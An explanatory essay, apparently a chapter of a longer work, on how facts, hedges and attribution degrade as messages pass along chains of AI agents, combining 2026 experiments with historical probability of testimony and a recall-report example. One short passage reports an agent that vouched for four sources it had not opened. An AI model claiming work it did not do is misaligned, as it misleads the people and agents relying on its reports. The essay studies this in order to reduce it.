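An agent that copies a batch number should make fewer mistakes than one that summarizes or classifies, but only experiments can show how many fewer. Two experiments from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In one, chains of agents lost two-thirds of the details in a short news story, while in the other they passed on nearly everything.

### A news story after a hundred relays

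Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, had a language model play the telephone game, in which people whisper a message down a line. They wrote a 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate three libraries and gave it to Gemini 3.0 Flash with the instruction "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent." A fresh copy of the model received the resulting message and the same instruction, and so on for 100 relays. The researchers ran the chain 100 times.

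They tracked 26 elements of the story, such as names, dates, sums of money and quotations. On average 8.8 of these, or 34%, remained at the end, in a message of about 50 words. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 relays, and the content hardly changed after that. Few real chains have anything like 100 relays, but even short ones may lose a lot, because the early relays, including all three in the recall report, fall in the steep part of the curve.

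Some kinds of element lasted much longer than others. The half-life in the last row is the number of relays after which half the elements of a given kind are gone.

| Kind of element | Example | Share remaining after 100 relays |
|---|---|---|
| Place name | Riverside | 100% |
| Organization | City Council | 50% |
| Dates | September 2026 | 35% |
| Vote count | 6–3 | 30% |
| Percentages, durations, quotations, claims and hedges | "likely to increase" | Under 25%, with half-lives of one to three relays |

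Hedges, the words that mark a claim as uncertain, had a half-life of one relay. The story contained only two hedges, so that figure means little, but the claims often survived after their hedges were dropped. The averages also hide differences between details of the same kind. Percentages as a group nearly disappeared, yet 88% of the people who later read a relayed version could give the share of residents who supported the project. The agents seem to have kept that main percentage and dropped the other three.

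In a further experiment on certainty alone, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners and weight, with wording that ranged from "speculative" to "biological certainty". On an assertiveness scale from 0 to 10, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 relays, they were all at about 4.4. The gap between the five more hedged versions and the five more assertive ones shrank from 3.06 points to 0.25.

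In this experiment, retelling made the hedged versions of a claim sound more certain and the overconfident versions sound more modest, so the recipient could no longer tell them apart. After a long chain of this kind, the purchasing agent would receive much the same moderately confident message whether the search agent was sure or guessing.

The researchers then recruited about 200 people for each kind of text, and each person read either the original or a version from the end of a chain. Readers of the original news story averaged 81% correct on four factual questions, compared with 42% for readers of the relayed version. Of those who read the relayed version, 2% knew how many jobs the project would create, and 1% could name the councilman who had opposed it. They noticed that something was missing and rated the story as less informative.

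People preferred the relayed versions of the sweetener texts. On a seven-point scale, credibility ratings rose from 3.78 to 4.42 for the hedged text and from 3.42 to 4.31 for the assertive one. Readers also thought the relayed versions expressed a more appropriate level of confidence, but readers were no more willing to use sweeteners. The study shows that readers can't rely on a confident, polished tone to tell them how sure the original writer was. It doesn't show that people trusted the same story more while learning less from it, because the recall scores and the credibility ratings come from different texts.

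Before people saw the relayed texts, the model rewrote each one for a human reader. This step restored none of the lost facts, and in a test with personal posts about changing jobs it did new damage. After 100 relays, 96% of the anxious posts still read as anxious, but after this one rewrite only 27% did, and most of the others had become hopeful. A recall warning is a very different kind of text, but an operator still has reason to compare the message a hospital manager receives with the version just before it.

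### Twelve facts in five formats

*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) tested the kind of message that agents send each other at work. Each chain started with a briefing of twelve invented facts, such as who owned a task, when it was due and which step had to come first. Each agent saw only the previous agent's message and had to pass on the complete briefing. After each of six relays, a strong model answered twelve questions from the message alone, and a program compared its answers with the original facts.

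When the relaying model was DeepSeek-v4-flash, at least 97.3% of answers were still correct after six relays. Most of the small loss occurred when the first agent put the briefing into the required format. Zeng also had each agent name the most urgent item before passing the briefing on. The messages became 24% to 53% longer, but accuracy changed by no more than 1.8 percentage points.

A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, ended with 61% to 82% of the answers correct, depending on the format. Two formats were prose, one free and one with an instruction to keep every fact and copy names and numbers exactly. The other three were structured: JSON with six fixed headings, key–value lines in which the agent chose a label for each fact, and triples that split each fact into a subject, a relation and an object.

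| Format, with the small model | Correct after one relay | Correct after six relays | Points lost in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose with the instruction to keep every fact | 96.2% | 81.7% | 14.5 |
| JSON with fixed headings | 80.0% | 75.3% | 4.7 |
| Key–value lines | 76.5% | 62.3% | 14.2 |
| Triples | 81.9% | 61.2% | 20.7 |

The small model made many mistakes when it first sorted the briefing into JSON but changed little after that, probably because each fact had a fixed place. Free prose lost 21.8 points after the first relay, the most of any format. If the trends continued, JSON would overtake the careful prose after nine or ten relays, though Zeng did not run chains that long. With the strong model, the choice of format hardly mattered. Careful prose scored 100% after six relays and used about a quarter fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) than JSON. Zeng therefore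 recommends choosing the format to suit the weakest model in the chain.

A fact can also go wrong while its wording stays intact. In three of the formats, the small model's messages contained the exact words of a fact 3 to 5 points more often than they supported the correct answer. This is consistent with messages that attach the right name to the wrong task. Similarly, "417" could reach the purchasing agent as another device's batch number, and a program that only searched the message for "417" would miss the error.

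Zeng also used a program to replace one responsible person's name with a plausible wrong one after the third relay of the small model's chains. Three relays later, the wrong name was still there in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format. The true name survived about as often in undisturbed copies of the same chains. The other eleven facts did not get noticeably worse.

No agent could have corrected the name, because nothing else in the briefing implied the right one. The rest of a message usually doesn't imply the right batch number either, so an accurate relay will pass on a mistaken "471" as faithfully as the correct number. An agent might catch an error that conflicts with something else in the message, but Zeng did not test such errors.

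### Why the two experiments disagree

The instructions probably account for most of the disagreement. Zeng's agents were told to pass on everything, while the other agents were told to share the important parts. An agent that leaves out how long the project will take has followed the second instruction, and repeating that instruction a hundred times asks each agent to summarize the previous agent's summary.

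*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of research that uses language models to simulate societies, repeated an earlier telephone game with 15 agents, each instructed to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". When those words were removed, the messages drifted from the original significantly faster. There was no statistically significant difference between asking for the greatest possible inaccuracy and giving no instruction at all.

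That last result doesn't show that the two groups were the same. The difference between them was fairly close to statistical significance (p = 0.079). The researchers also measured accuracy by overall similarity of meaning, so a message that changed batch 417 to batch 471 would score almost as well as a correct one. Still, it seems that an operator who wants an accurate relay should ask for one.

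Model strength explains the spread within Zeng's results, but it can't explain the gap between the two experiments. Gemini 3.0 Flash is far more capable than a model with 1.5 billion parameters, yet its chains kept about a third of the tracked elements and the small model's kept at least 61%. (The small model's chains were also much shorter, which must have helped.)

The experiments also counted different things. Zeng's facts were names, quantities, deadlines, dependencies and prohibitions. They included no hedges or quotations, which were among the first things to disappear from the library story. The 97.3% figure therefore measures how well a strong model can copy details such as a batch number, but not whether it would keep a hedge such as "probably".

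Chains also differ in whether agents copy the message or turn it into something else. Zeng cites a study of delegated planning in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages, and attributes such collapses to stages that transform what they receive. *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades* (Fernandez, 2026) compared several transformations in a chain of three agents. The first agent wrote a neutral report of a political claim, the second evaluated the report, and the third rated the claim's truth from the evaluation alone.

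Fernandez tested whether true and false claims stayed distinguishable by converting each text into a point in a mathematical space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. Fernandez then measured the average distance between the centres of groups of claims with different true ratings. Neutral rewriting left this distance almost unchanged, at 0.1484 against 0.1480 for the original claims, while critical evaluation reduced it by 10.3%. In a separate sample, passing the report on unchanged also preserved the distance. A balanced list of points for and against reduced it by 28.3%, and a score from 1 to 10 reduced it by 21.5%.

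Fernandez used 500 claims, split equally among five grades of truth, and the last agent gave 91% of them a middling rating of "half-true" or "barely-true". If the summarizing agent had to give a balanced assessment of the recall notice, it might similarly report moderate concern about batch 417 to the purchasing agent, even though the notice ordered hospitals to stop using the batch.

Distance between groups is only a rough guide to quality, though. When Fernandez asked the evaluating agent to look for signs of credibility, the texts became easier to tell apart, with the groups further apart than in the original claims, but the final ratings were heavily biased towards "true".

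### Keeping the values and losing how they fit together

A relay can keep every number in a message and still make the message useless. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured this by having 21 open models of up to 24 billion parameters solve mathematics problems in several stages. In one version, each stage received only the previous stage's output, and in the other it also received the original problem. The researchers call the difference in accuracy the decomposition tax.

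The largest drop in accuracy was 40.5 percentage points, for Gemma-3-12B, which solved 55.5% of one set of problems when every stage could see the problem but 15.0% when each stage depended on the last. A newer model, Gemma-4-12B, still lost 37.0 points. Gemma-3-12B solved 79.5% when it did the whole job in a single step. In a control experiment on an easier set of problems, the researchers gave three models the problem's layout with nearly all the words blanked out. Accuracy didn't recover, so the missing content had caused the loss.

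Much of the tax came from the wording of one stage's instructions. In a three-stage version, the first agent had to pass on "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked". Some agents also had to include "every relationship stated between them". The table gives the tax for Gemma-3-12B, in percentage points.

| What the first agent had to pass on | As prose | As a list |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities and the question | 11.5 | 36.5 |
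| Quantities, the question and the relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |

Asking for the relationships between details reduced the drop in performance from using lists for all nine models that Bu and colleagues tried on this set of problems, and for three of four on the easier set. This helps because a list can leave out how the details relate. Suppose the recall notice covers only units from batch 417 that were sold with charger B before March. A list that reads "417, charger B, March" contains every detail but doesn't show which devices are dangerous. The omission is also hard for the next agent to notice, because everything on the list is correct.

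### What the writer has not worked out

Better instructions help only if the agent knows what matters. Liu studied this in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), using 56 small text games whose rules the players had to discover. Each game's rules fit into 300 characters, and an agent that received them in that form nearly always won. Liu compared one agent that played eight rounds and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that each played one round and left the next a note of at most 300 characters.

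All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. The chain lost between 19% and 48% of what the single agent gained from its memory, with the smallest loss in GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the study. For most of the models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent did in its fourth round.

Three things change at once when an agent writes a note for a successor, and Liu measured the effect of each separately. Changing agents alone did not lower scores, since new agents with the complete record of earlier rounds did about as well as the agent that had played them. A single compression of the record into 300 characters lowered scores by 0.72 to 0.92 marks out of five on the games where the chains had lost most. Writing each note from the previous note lowered the two strongest models' scores by a further 1.08 and 1.82 marks, which was 82% and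 70% of their total loss on those games. Both models recovered this loss when the writer could read the full record.

Liu also asked the writers to mark what they had verified, to revise the old note, or to keep a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. None of this made much difference. One round often produced an observation that made sense only alongside those from other rounds. The agent couldn't tell that it mattered and left it out, so the next agent had nothing to compare with its own experience.

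The notes fit this explanation. For the two strongest models, a rule that was correct in one note was still correct in the next 87% to 89% of the time. A missing rule appeared in the next note only 14% or 15% of the time. Wrong rules were rare, but the next writer repeated at least about half of them and corrected at most a fifth.

A recall report is simpler than a game with hidden rules, because the answer is in the notice. But the search agent might see that the notice uses an old style of serial number and leave that out as unimportant. If the purchasing agent knows that only one factory still uses that style, the detail could have settled which devices the notice covers. Telling the search agent to include everything important would not have helped, because it had no way of knowing that this detail was important.

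### How a guess becomes a firm premise

Sometimes an agent has registered its own uncertainty, but that information doesn't reach the next agent. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain how this can happen without any agent misreporting. An agent has to settle on one option to run a search, call a tool or fill in a form, and the next agent receives that choice without the probabilities behind it.

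Shi and colleagues give the example of an agent that chooses between three search queries. The agent sends the same query whether it assigns them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 or 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. They describe the handoff as a function that turns a set of probabilities into a single output. Because many different sets lead to the same output, nobody can recover the probabilities from the output.

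They use entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, to measure what disappears. Entropy is zero when one option is certain and largest when all options are equally likely. It is about 0.23 for the confident choice above and about 1.10 for the near-tie, almost the maximum for three options. After the handoff it is zero in both cases, so nearly five times as much information about the agent's doubt is lost in the near-tie.

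Suppose the search agent is working from a blurred scan and gives 417, 477 and 411 those same probabilities of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The form has one field for the batch number, so the agent enters 417. The summarizing agent then writes "Batch 417 is under recall", and the coordinating agent gives that sentence as its reason for stopping the order, even though 417 was more likely wrong than right. Each message also looks complete and correctly filled in, so the next agent can easily assume that someone has verified it. Shi and colleagues call this confidence laundering.

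Stating doubt in words helps only if later agents keep those words. In the library experiment, hedges disappeared as messages got shorter, but *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that models also changed how certain a text sounded when its length changed by no more than one word. The rewritten texts stayed close to the originals in overall meaning, so a general similarity check would not have caught the change. The study's medical records had about three times as many markers of uncertainty per 100 words as its texts about scientific findings, so repeated paraphrasing had more of them to remove.

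The style of a hedge may also affect whether it gets passed on. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that conversational hedges became less common in summaries of Japanese YouTube videos, while formal ones held steady or increased slightly. If the same is true of messages between agents, "I'm not really sure I read that right" is less likely to reach the purchasing agent than "possibly 417".

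### Ways of carrying uncertainty

Besides sending words, an agent can attach a number to its answer or pass on some of the model's internal state. Shi and colleagues used a small model, Qwen-1.5B, to compare these options. The model answered questions by searching the web. It answered each question 20 times, and the researchers grouped the answers by meaning. Widely scattered answers meant the model was uncertain.

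They then tested how well a second component could recognize the uncertain cases from a single answer. It did best when it also received information from the model's hidden states, the numbers a model computes on the way to its output. A confidence score or a description in words helped less, but each still beat the answer alone. In another comparison, some signal of uncertainty reduced overconfidence in every receiving model they tried.

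The advantage of hidden states is less useful than it looks. The researchers defined uncertainty as variation between answers, so a model that made the same mistake 20 times would count as certain. They also measured only whether the receiver could detect uncertainty, not whether it made better decisions as a result. And hidden states are available only to someone who can see inside the first model and connect it to the second, while agents from different companies normally exchange only text.

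For most chains, then, the practical choice is between words and numbers. Zeng's results suggest that a strong model told to copy everything would deliver "36%" intact, whereas the library story's percentages mostly disappeared when agents chose what was important. But the purchasing agent can't tell from a number alone whether the scan is blurred and it should get a better copy, or the notice is old and it should look for a newer one.

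It may also be unclear whose number it is. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, a survey of the subject, describe a complete statement of uncertainty as having six parts:

| Part | In the recall example |
|---|---|
| The signal | 36% |
| What it is about | Whether the notice lists batch 417 |
| What it is for | Deciding whether to get a clearer copy |
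| Where it is available | A field in the message |
| Whose uncertainty it is | The search agent's |
| Who acts on it | The purchasing agent |

A summarizing agent could truthfully add "95% confident" and mean that it had condensed the search agent's report correctly. Without the second and fifth parts, the purchasing agent might take this as a 95% chance that batch 417 is under recall.

Even a complete statement is only as reliable as the judgement behind it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested how people respond to hedges from an AI system. When the researchers hedged only the wrong answers, acceptance of those answers fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of correct answers barely changed. They could do this because they knew which answers were wrong, which an AI system usually has to judge for itself.

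When the system placed its own hedges, 69% of them were on wrong answers. People's acceptance of the errors it flagged fell from 57% to 41%, and their acceptance of correct answers it flagged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%. They also accepted slightly more of the errors it failed to flag, perhaps because they took the absence of a hedge as reassurance. None of these differences was statistically significant, and an AI recipient might respond differently. Still, the pattern is a reason for a relaying agent to pass on the hedges it receives and not add others out of caution.

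### What a relaying agent should preserve

These experiments suggest several things an agent should keep when it rewrites a message. In the examples, the notice covers only units sold with charger B, and the search agent had a blurred scan.

| What to preserve | What an agent might write | What it should write |
|---|---|---|
| Exact values | "One batch is affected" | "Batch 417" |
| Relationships between them | "Batch 417, charger B" | "Batch 417, but only units sold with charger B" |
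| Hedges, with the reason | "The batch number is 417" | "Possibly 417 (36%); the scan is blurred, and 477 is almost as likely" |
| Attribution | "Batch 417 is under recall" | "According to the manufacturer's notice of 2 June" |
| What the agent did itself | "I can confirm the recall" | "The search agent told me this; I have not opened the notice" |

Attribution needs particular care because agents tend to drop it even when they keep the content. In another of Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiments, a text about data privacy set out three points of view and presented each as something that people believe. After 100 relays, an average of 0.91 of the three remained. The messages had also shifted from reporting what different people thought to explaining the issue as a framework with pillars or principles. A recipient of such a message can't trace a view back to the person who held it.

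The difference between "I found" and "I was told" matters most when several agents repeat the same claim. If the search, summarizing and coordinating agents each write that batch 417 is under recall, the purchasing agent may count three separate readings of the notice. If two of them write that they were told, the purchasing agent can tell that only one agent read the notice, and which one to ask about the scan.

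Attribution makes messages longer, and they grow with each relay if agents describe every step in prose. It is better to put the original source, the exact value and the original hedge in fixed fields that every later agent copies without rewording, and to keep the full history in the provenance record. Zeng's results with JSON suggest that even a weak model would change such fields slowly once they were filled in correctly. But Zeng used fixed headings for people, quantities and deadlines, not for hedges or sources, so an operator should test this method before relying on it.

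An agent can also write "I found" when it found nothing. In the study by Shekkizhar and colleagues, the lead agent in effect did this when it vouched for four outlets it had not opened. The software that runs the agents should therefore fill in that field from its own log.

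## Calculating how far confidence should fall with each relay

The experiments measure how much of a message survives, but the purchasing agent has to decide how strongly to believe the message it receives. Philosophers and mathematicians worked on this problem in the late seventeenth century. They were mostly thinking of history and scripture, where reports had passed through many people and nobody could question the first witness.

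### Testimony at compound interest

John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, argued that "each remove weakens the force of the proof". A credible person vouching for something they know is good evidence, an equally credible person repeating it is weaker evidence, and hearsay of hearsay is weaker still. Locke took this from English law, under which courts accepted an attested copy of a record but never a copy of a copy. He complained that some people thought an opinion grew stronger as more people repeated it over the centuries.

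Locke gave no numbers, but an anonymous essay of 1699, *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony*, did. Scholars now attribute it to George Hooper, Bishop of Bath and Wells. Suppose a reporter whose word gives you five-sixths of certainty tells you that you have come into £1,200. Hooper treats this news as worth the same as having £1,000 for certain. If the reporter heard it from someone equally credible, it is worth five-sixths of £1,000, or about £833, and a third such reporter reduces it to about £694. In general, if each of n reporters passes on a share p of certainty, the share left at the end is pⁿ.

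Hooper noticed that this is the arithmetic of compound interest. At 6% a year, £106 due next year is worth £100 now, and a sum due in twelve years is worth about half its face value. So if each reporter passes on 100/106 of the certainty, about half remains after twelve reporters, and the report is then about as likely to be false as true. If each passes on 100/101, it takes 70 reporters to halve the certainty, and at 1000/1001 it takes 695. For the recall report, with each relay right 95% of the time, the rule gives 86% after three relays.

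If each relay takes away some conviction, a long enough chain should eventually leave none. David Hume considers this problem in *Of Unphilosophical Probability*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. Our knowledge of Julius Caesar depends on an enormous number of retellings and copies, yet it seems absurd that our descendants could come to doubt that he existed. Hume replies that the links are nearly all of one kind and depend on the fidelity of printers and copyists. "After we know one we know all of them", so the mind moves easily along the chain and keeps its conviction to the end.

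That explains why people go on believing in Caesar, but it doesn't show that they are right to. They would believe just as easily if the history had passed through a thousand careless copyists. A better defence of ancient history is that copyists make few serious mistakes. Hooper had already calculated that if each written copy lasts a century and passes on 100/101 of the certainty, the certainty takes 7,000 years to fall to half.

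Hume's remark is still useful for AI agents because, if all the agents in a chain run the same model and do the same job, one measured error rate covers every link. But the agents may also misread the same notices, which is a reason to measure the whole chain as well.

### Falling to the prior

Hooper's rule has a flaw that shows up in long chains. After 24 relays at 100/106 each, confidence falls to about a quarter, so by his reckoning the report is about three times as likely to be false as true. If the same chain had instead reported that batch 417 is not under recall, that report would also deserve a confidence of about a quarter, leaving about three quarters for a recall. The purchasing agent would then have to be more confident of a recall after hearing that there was none than after hearing that there was one.

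A report relayed by many careless reporters should carry no weight, so the recipient's belief should return to what it was before the report arrived. Hooper's product goes to zero instead, because it counts only the cases in which every reporter was accurate. It leaves out what the recipient already knew and the cases in which mistakes cancel out.

In *Mémoire sur l'application du Calcul des probabilités à la valeur du témoignage* (1797), Prevost and Lhuilier accounted for mistakes that cancel out. When the answer can only be yes or no, "a witness lying on a lie restores the truth". Two relays that are each right 95% of the time therefore give the right answer with probability 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.905. Multiplying the two accuracies alone gives 0.9025. The difference is small here but grows with the length of the chain.

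The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found the general formula. Laplace, in *De la probabilité des témoignages*, a chapter of his main work on probability, imagines that someone draws one ticket from an urn of n tickets and that a chain of witnesses passes on its number. If the witnesses are right with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the final report is right with probability

1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × the product of all the terms (n·p − 1)/(n − 1).

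Each term is below one, so the product shrinks as the chain gets longer, and the total approaches 1/n, the prior probability that this ticket was drawn. When n is infinite, the formula becomes Hooper's product, because the prior probability of any particular ticket is zero and a second mistake will almost never restore the truth.

So Hooper's rule works for open-ended questions but not for yes/no ones. Laplace used it without mentioning this limit in a book for general readers, *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902). He calculates that an event reported through twenty successive witnesses, each 90% reliable, has a probability below one in eight, and he compares the effect to looking at an object through many panes of glass. For a yes/no question that started as an even bet, his own formula would give about 51%.

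### Asking which batch, or asking about batch 417

Laplace also shows that belief depends on how many different false reports a witness could have made. If a witness who is right 95% of the time names the ticket drawn from an urn, the report deserves 95% confidence, whether the urn held ten tickets or a million. But if the urn holds one white ball and nine black ones, and the same witness reports that a white ball was drawn, the report deserves only 68% confidence. This is because a witness who is mistaken about a ticket could name any of the others and would seldom name this one, whereas a witness who is mistaken about a black ball can only say "white".

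Before asking whether batch 417 is under recall, the purchasing agent gave a recall a 10% chance, the same as in the example with one white ball in ten. If a single relay with a 5% error rate reports a recall, the probability rises to the same 68%.

The purchasing agent could do much better by asking which batch was recalled. Suppose the manufacturer has recalled exactly one of its 1,000 batches, each equally likely. If the answer after three relays is "417", it is right about 86% of the time, even though the prior probability for that batch was only 0.1%. This assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the other batches. Laplace warned that they may not be, since people more easily mistake a numbered ticket for one that looks similar. Likewise, "471" or "477" would turn into "417" more often than "902" would. The advantage disappears if the agents know that the buyer is interested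 in batch 417 and fill in that number when they have lost the real one.

### The recall report, relay by relay

For a yes/no claim, the calculation needs only the error rate e of each relay, the number of relays n and the recipient's prior. Call q the probability that the message matches the notice. The next message can match it in two ways. Either the agent received the right answer and kept it, or it received the wrong answer and reversed it:

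new q = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e.

Subtracting one half from both sides shows that each relay multiplies the distance between q and one half by 1 − 2e. The notice itself has q = 1, so after n relays

q = (1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ) / 2.

A recalled batch produces a "recalled" message with probability q, and any other batch produces one with probability 1 − q. The likelihood ratio, q/(1 − q), is how many times as probable this message is if the claim is true as if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, the recipient multiplies the prior odds by this ratio. A prior of 10% means odds of 1 to 9.

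| Relays | q | Likelihood ratio | Belief in a recall after "recalled" | Belief in a recall after "not recalled" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 19 | 68% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 0.905 | 9.5 | 51% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.8645 | 6.4 | 41% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 0.674 | 2.1 | 19% | 5.1% |
| 50 | 0.503 | 1.01 | 10.1% | 9.9% |

In the third row, the purchasing agent should think a recall less likely than not, even though the chain is right more than 86% of the time. If the manufacturer has recalled 100 out of 1,000 batches, the chain will correctly report about 86 of them as recalled, but it will also wrongly report about 122 of the other 900 as recalled. So only about 86 of the 208 messages that report a recall are true.

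The last column shows that if the message is "not recalled", a longer chain should leave the purchasing agent *more* worried about a recall, so it is misleading to say that confidence simply falls with distance. Both columns move towards 10% as the chain grows. Confidence should also fall far less for unsurprising messages than for surprising ones. After three relays, the agent should still be about 98% confident in "not recalled".

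The error rate in the formula has to be the rate for this particular answer, which will be lower than the share of messages containing any mistake. In Hooper's example, a reporter tells a story with six equally notable details and has a five-sixths chance of getting all of them right. If a faulty telling spoils just one detail, the chance that any given detail is right is 35/36. An operator who counted every misspelt address as an error would make the purchasing agent far too doubtful about the recall.

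### False alarms and missed recalls

The calculation so far assumes that each relay is as likely to invent a recall as to lose one. Real agents probably make one of these errors more often than the other, and the difference matters a lot when the claim is surprising.

Suppose each relay changes "recalled" to "not recalled" 9% of the time and makes the opposite mistake 1% of the time. After three relays, a recalled batch produces a "recalled" message about 76% of the time, and a batch that was not recalled produces one 2.7% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 28, and belief in a recall should be 76%. If the two error rates are swapped, the ratio is 4 and belief should be 31%.

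A developer who tested either agent on equal numbers of recalled and unrecalled batches would report the same 95% accuracy. For a rare event, an operator should therefore check an agent's false alarm rate, which can't be worked out from the overall score alone.

The formula also assumes that an agent can't tell a wrong answer from a right one and so reverses both equally often. With a 5% error rate, a planted wrong answer to a yes/no question would still be wrong three relays later about 86% of the time. This roughly fits Zeng's test, in which a planted wrong name survived three more relays in 83% to 100% of chains. But a wrong name, unlike a wrong yes/no answer, has almost no chance of turning back into the right one by accident, so Hooper's product is the better guide for names.

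### What a missing hedge is worth

The same method works for things that are absent from a message. For example, we can use it to estimate how much the lack of a "possibly" in the summary that reaches the purchasing agent shows about whether the search agent was sure.

Suppose a hedge survives each relay half the time, roughly as in Ghafouri and Ferrara's library story. It then survives three relays with probability 1/8, so a hedged report arrives without its hedge 7 times in 8. If agents never add hedges of their own, a report that started without one always arrives without one. When a report arrives without a hedge, the likelihood ratio in favour of an unhedged source is therefore 1 ÷ (7/8), or about 1.14.

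A ratio that close to 1 is very weak evidence. A purchasing agent that started at 50% on whether the search agent had hedged should move only to about 53%. After a single relay, the ratio would have been 2, and the purchasing agent should have moved to 67%.

In the recall example, suppose half of all scans are blurred, and the search agent always marks a number from a blurred scan as doubtful. Numbers from clear scans are right 95% of the time and numbers from blurred ones 36% of the time. A recipient that took the plain sentence "Batch 417 is under recall" as a sign of a clear scan would be 95% confident in the number. But after three relays there is a 47% chance that the scan was blurred, so its confidence should be about 67%, before allowing for other mistakes along the way.

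Better instructions can make a missing hedge informative again. If agents copied hedges 90% of the time, a missing hedge after three relays would have a likelihood ratio of 3.7, enough to raise a 50% probability that the original report had no hedge to 79%. A hedge that does arrive is strong evidence that the original had one, regardless of the number of relays, provided the agents don't add hedges of their own.

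### Multiplying, taking the weakest link and discounting

The relays in a real chain are rarely equally reliable. If four relays have reliabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.99, multiplying them gives 0.84. The weakest-link rule gives 0.90 because it uses only the worst relay. For a yes/no claim with symmetrical errors, the exact figure is 0.85. To calculate it, 2p − 1 is worked out for each relay, where p is its reliability. The results, 0.98, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.98, are multiplied together, and the product is increased by one and halved.

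The weakest-link rule seems to do little harm in this chain, and it is exactly right if the better agents fail only on notices where the worst one also fails. The chance that no agent fails is then 0.90. If no two agents ever fail on the same notice, their failure rates add up to 0.17, and the chance that no agent fails is 0.83. Any other pattern of overlap gives a chance between 0.83 and 0.90.

With twenty relays of 0.95 each, the failure rates add up to one, so by the same reasoning the chance that every relay is correct could be anywhere from 0 to 0.95. The weakest-link rule always takes the top of the range, so it would give a chain of twenty relays, or two hundred, the same 0.95 as a single relay. If failures are independent, all twenty relays are correct only 36% of the time.

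Hadith scholars and Raja's registry both grade a chain by its weakest member, which is partly justified because verbal grades like "reliable" and "acceptable" can't be multiplied. The lowest grade is a sound upper limit on the chain's quality, but a registry that uses it should also lower the grade for every few relays, or at least show the recipient how many there were.

Computer scientists who study trust between machines often use another rule, called trust discounting. It comes from subjective logic, which Jøsang sets out in *Subjective Logic* (2016). An opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty (a lack of evidence either way), which add up to one. It also has a base rate, which *Exploring Different Types of Trust Propagation* describes as the probability in the absence of evidence. To get a single probability, you multiply the uncertainty by the base rate and add the result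 to the belief. Jøsang gives the example of an opinion with belief 0.4, disbelief 0.2, uncertainty 0.4 and a base rate of 0.9, which gives a probability of 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.76.

Suppose an inspection agent's opinion that a batch has passed its safety test is 0.4 belief, 0.2 disbelief and 0.4 uncertainty. Nine batches in ten pass, so the base rate is 0.9 and the opinion gives a probability of 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.76. If the purchasing agent trusts the inspection agent only halfway, discounting halves the belief and the disbelief and moves the rest into uncertainty. The opinion becomes 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, and the probability rises to 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.83. The purchasing agent ends up more confident than the agent it half distrusts, which is right because most batches pass and the inspection agent's doubts have lost half their weight. Discounting moves the probability toward the base rate,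 as a sensible rule should, whereas Hooper's product would keep falling.

The rules give very different results for a firm report that batch 417 is under recall. The table again uses a 10% prior, and its figure for Hooper's rule is the product itself, which Hooper treated as the degree of belief.

| Rule | Belief after relays of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.99 | Belief after twenty relays of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
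| Hooper's product | 84% | 36% |
| Weakest link, then Bayes' rule | 50% | 68% |
| Yes/no formula, then Bayes' rule | 38% | 12% |
| Trust discounting | 85% | 42% |

The gap between 38% and 85% comes from different assumptions about what an agent does when it fails. The yes/no formula assumes that the agent reverses the answer, so every failure on an unrecalled batch creates a false alarm. Discounting is exactly right if the failing agent loses the report and makes up an answer, saying "recalled" as often as batches really are recalled, which is one time in ten. False alarms would then be rare.

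Prevost and Lhuilier report that an earlier mathematician, Lambert, had already distinguished these failures. A witness can tell the truth, tell a falsehood, or speak carelessly on a subject they know little about, and a careless statement proves nothing either way.

A language model that has lost the batch's status may write whatever such reports usually contain. It then behaves much like the careless witness, so discounting works fairly well for it. A model that drops a "not", or confuses a recall with the withdrawal of a recall, reverses the answer. An operator can find out which error is more common by sending unrecalled batches through the chain and counting how many are reported as recalled.

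### When a relay can raise confidence

Locke held that "no probability can rise higher than its first original". A claim that rests on one witness is no more credible than that witness, even if hundreds of people cite it afterwards. The data processing inequality is a precise version of this idea from information theory.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply it to agents. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the first agent has in its context, and M the message it writes from C. Then

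I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other on average. There is a simple argument for this. Anyone who has C could write the message M for themselves and then do whatever the recipient of M would have done, so having C can't put an ideal reader at a disadvantage.

In the recall example, the purchasing agent starts with 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and reading the notice correctly would remove all of it. A message relayed once removes 0.30 bits on average, compared with 0.17 after three relays and 0.03 after ten.

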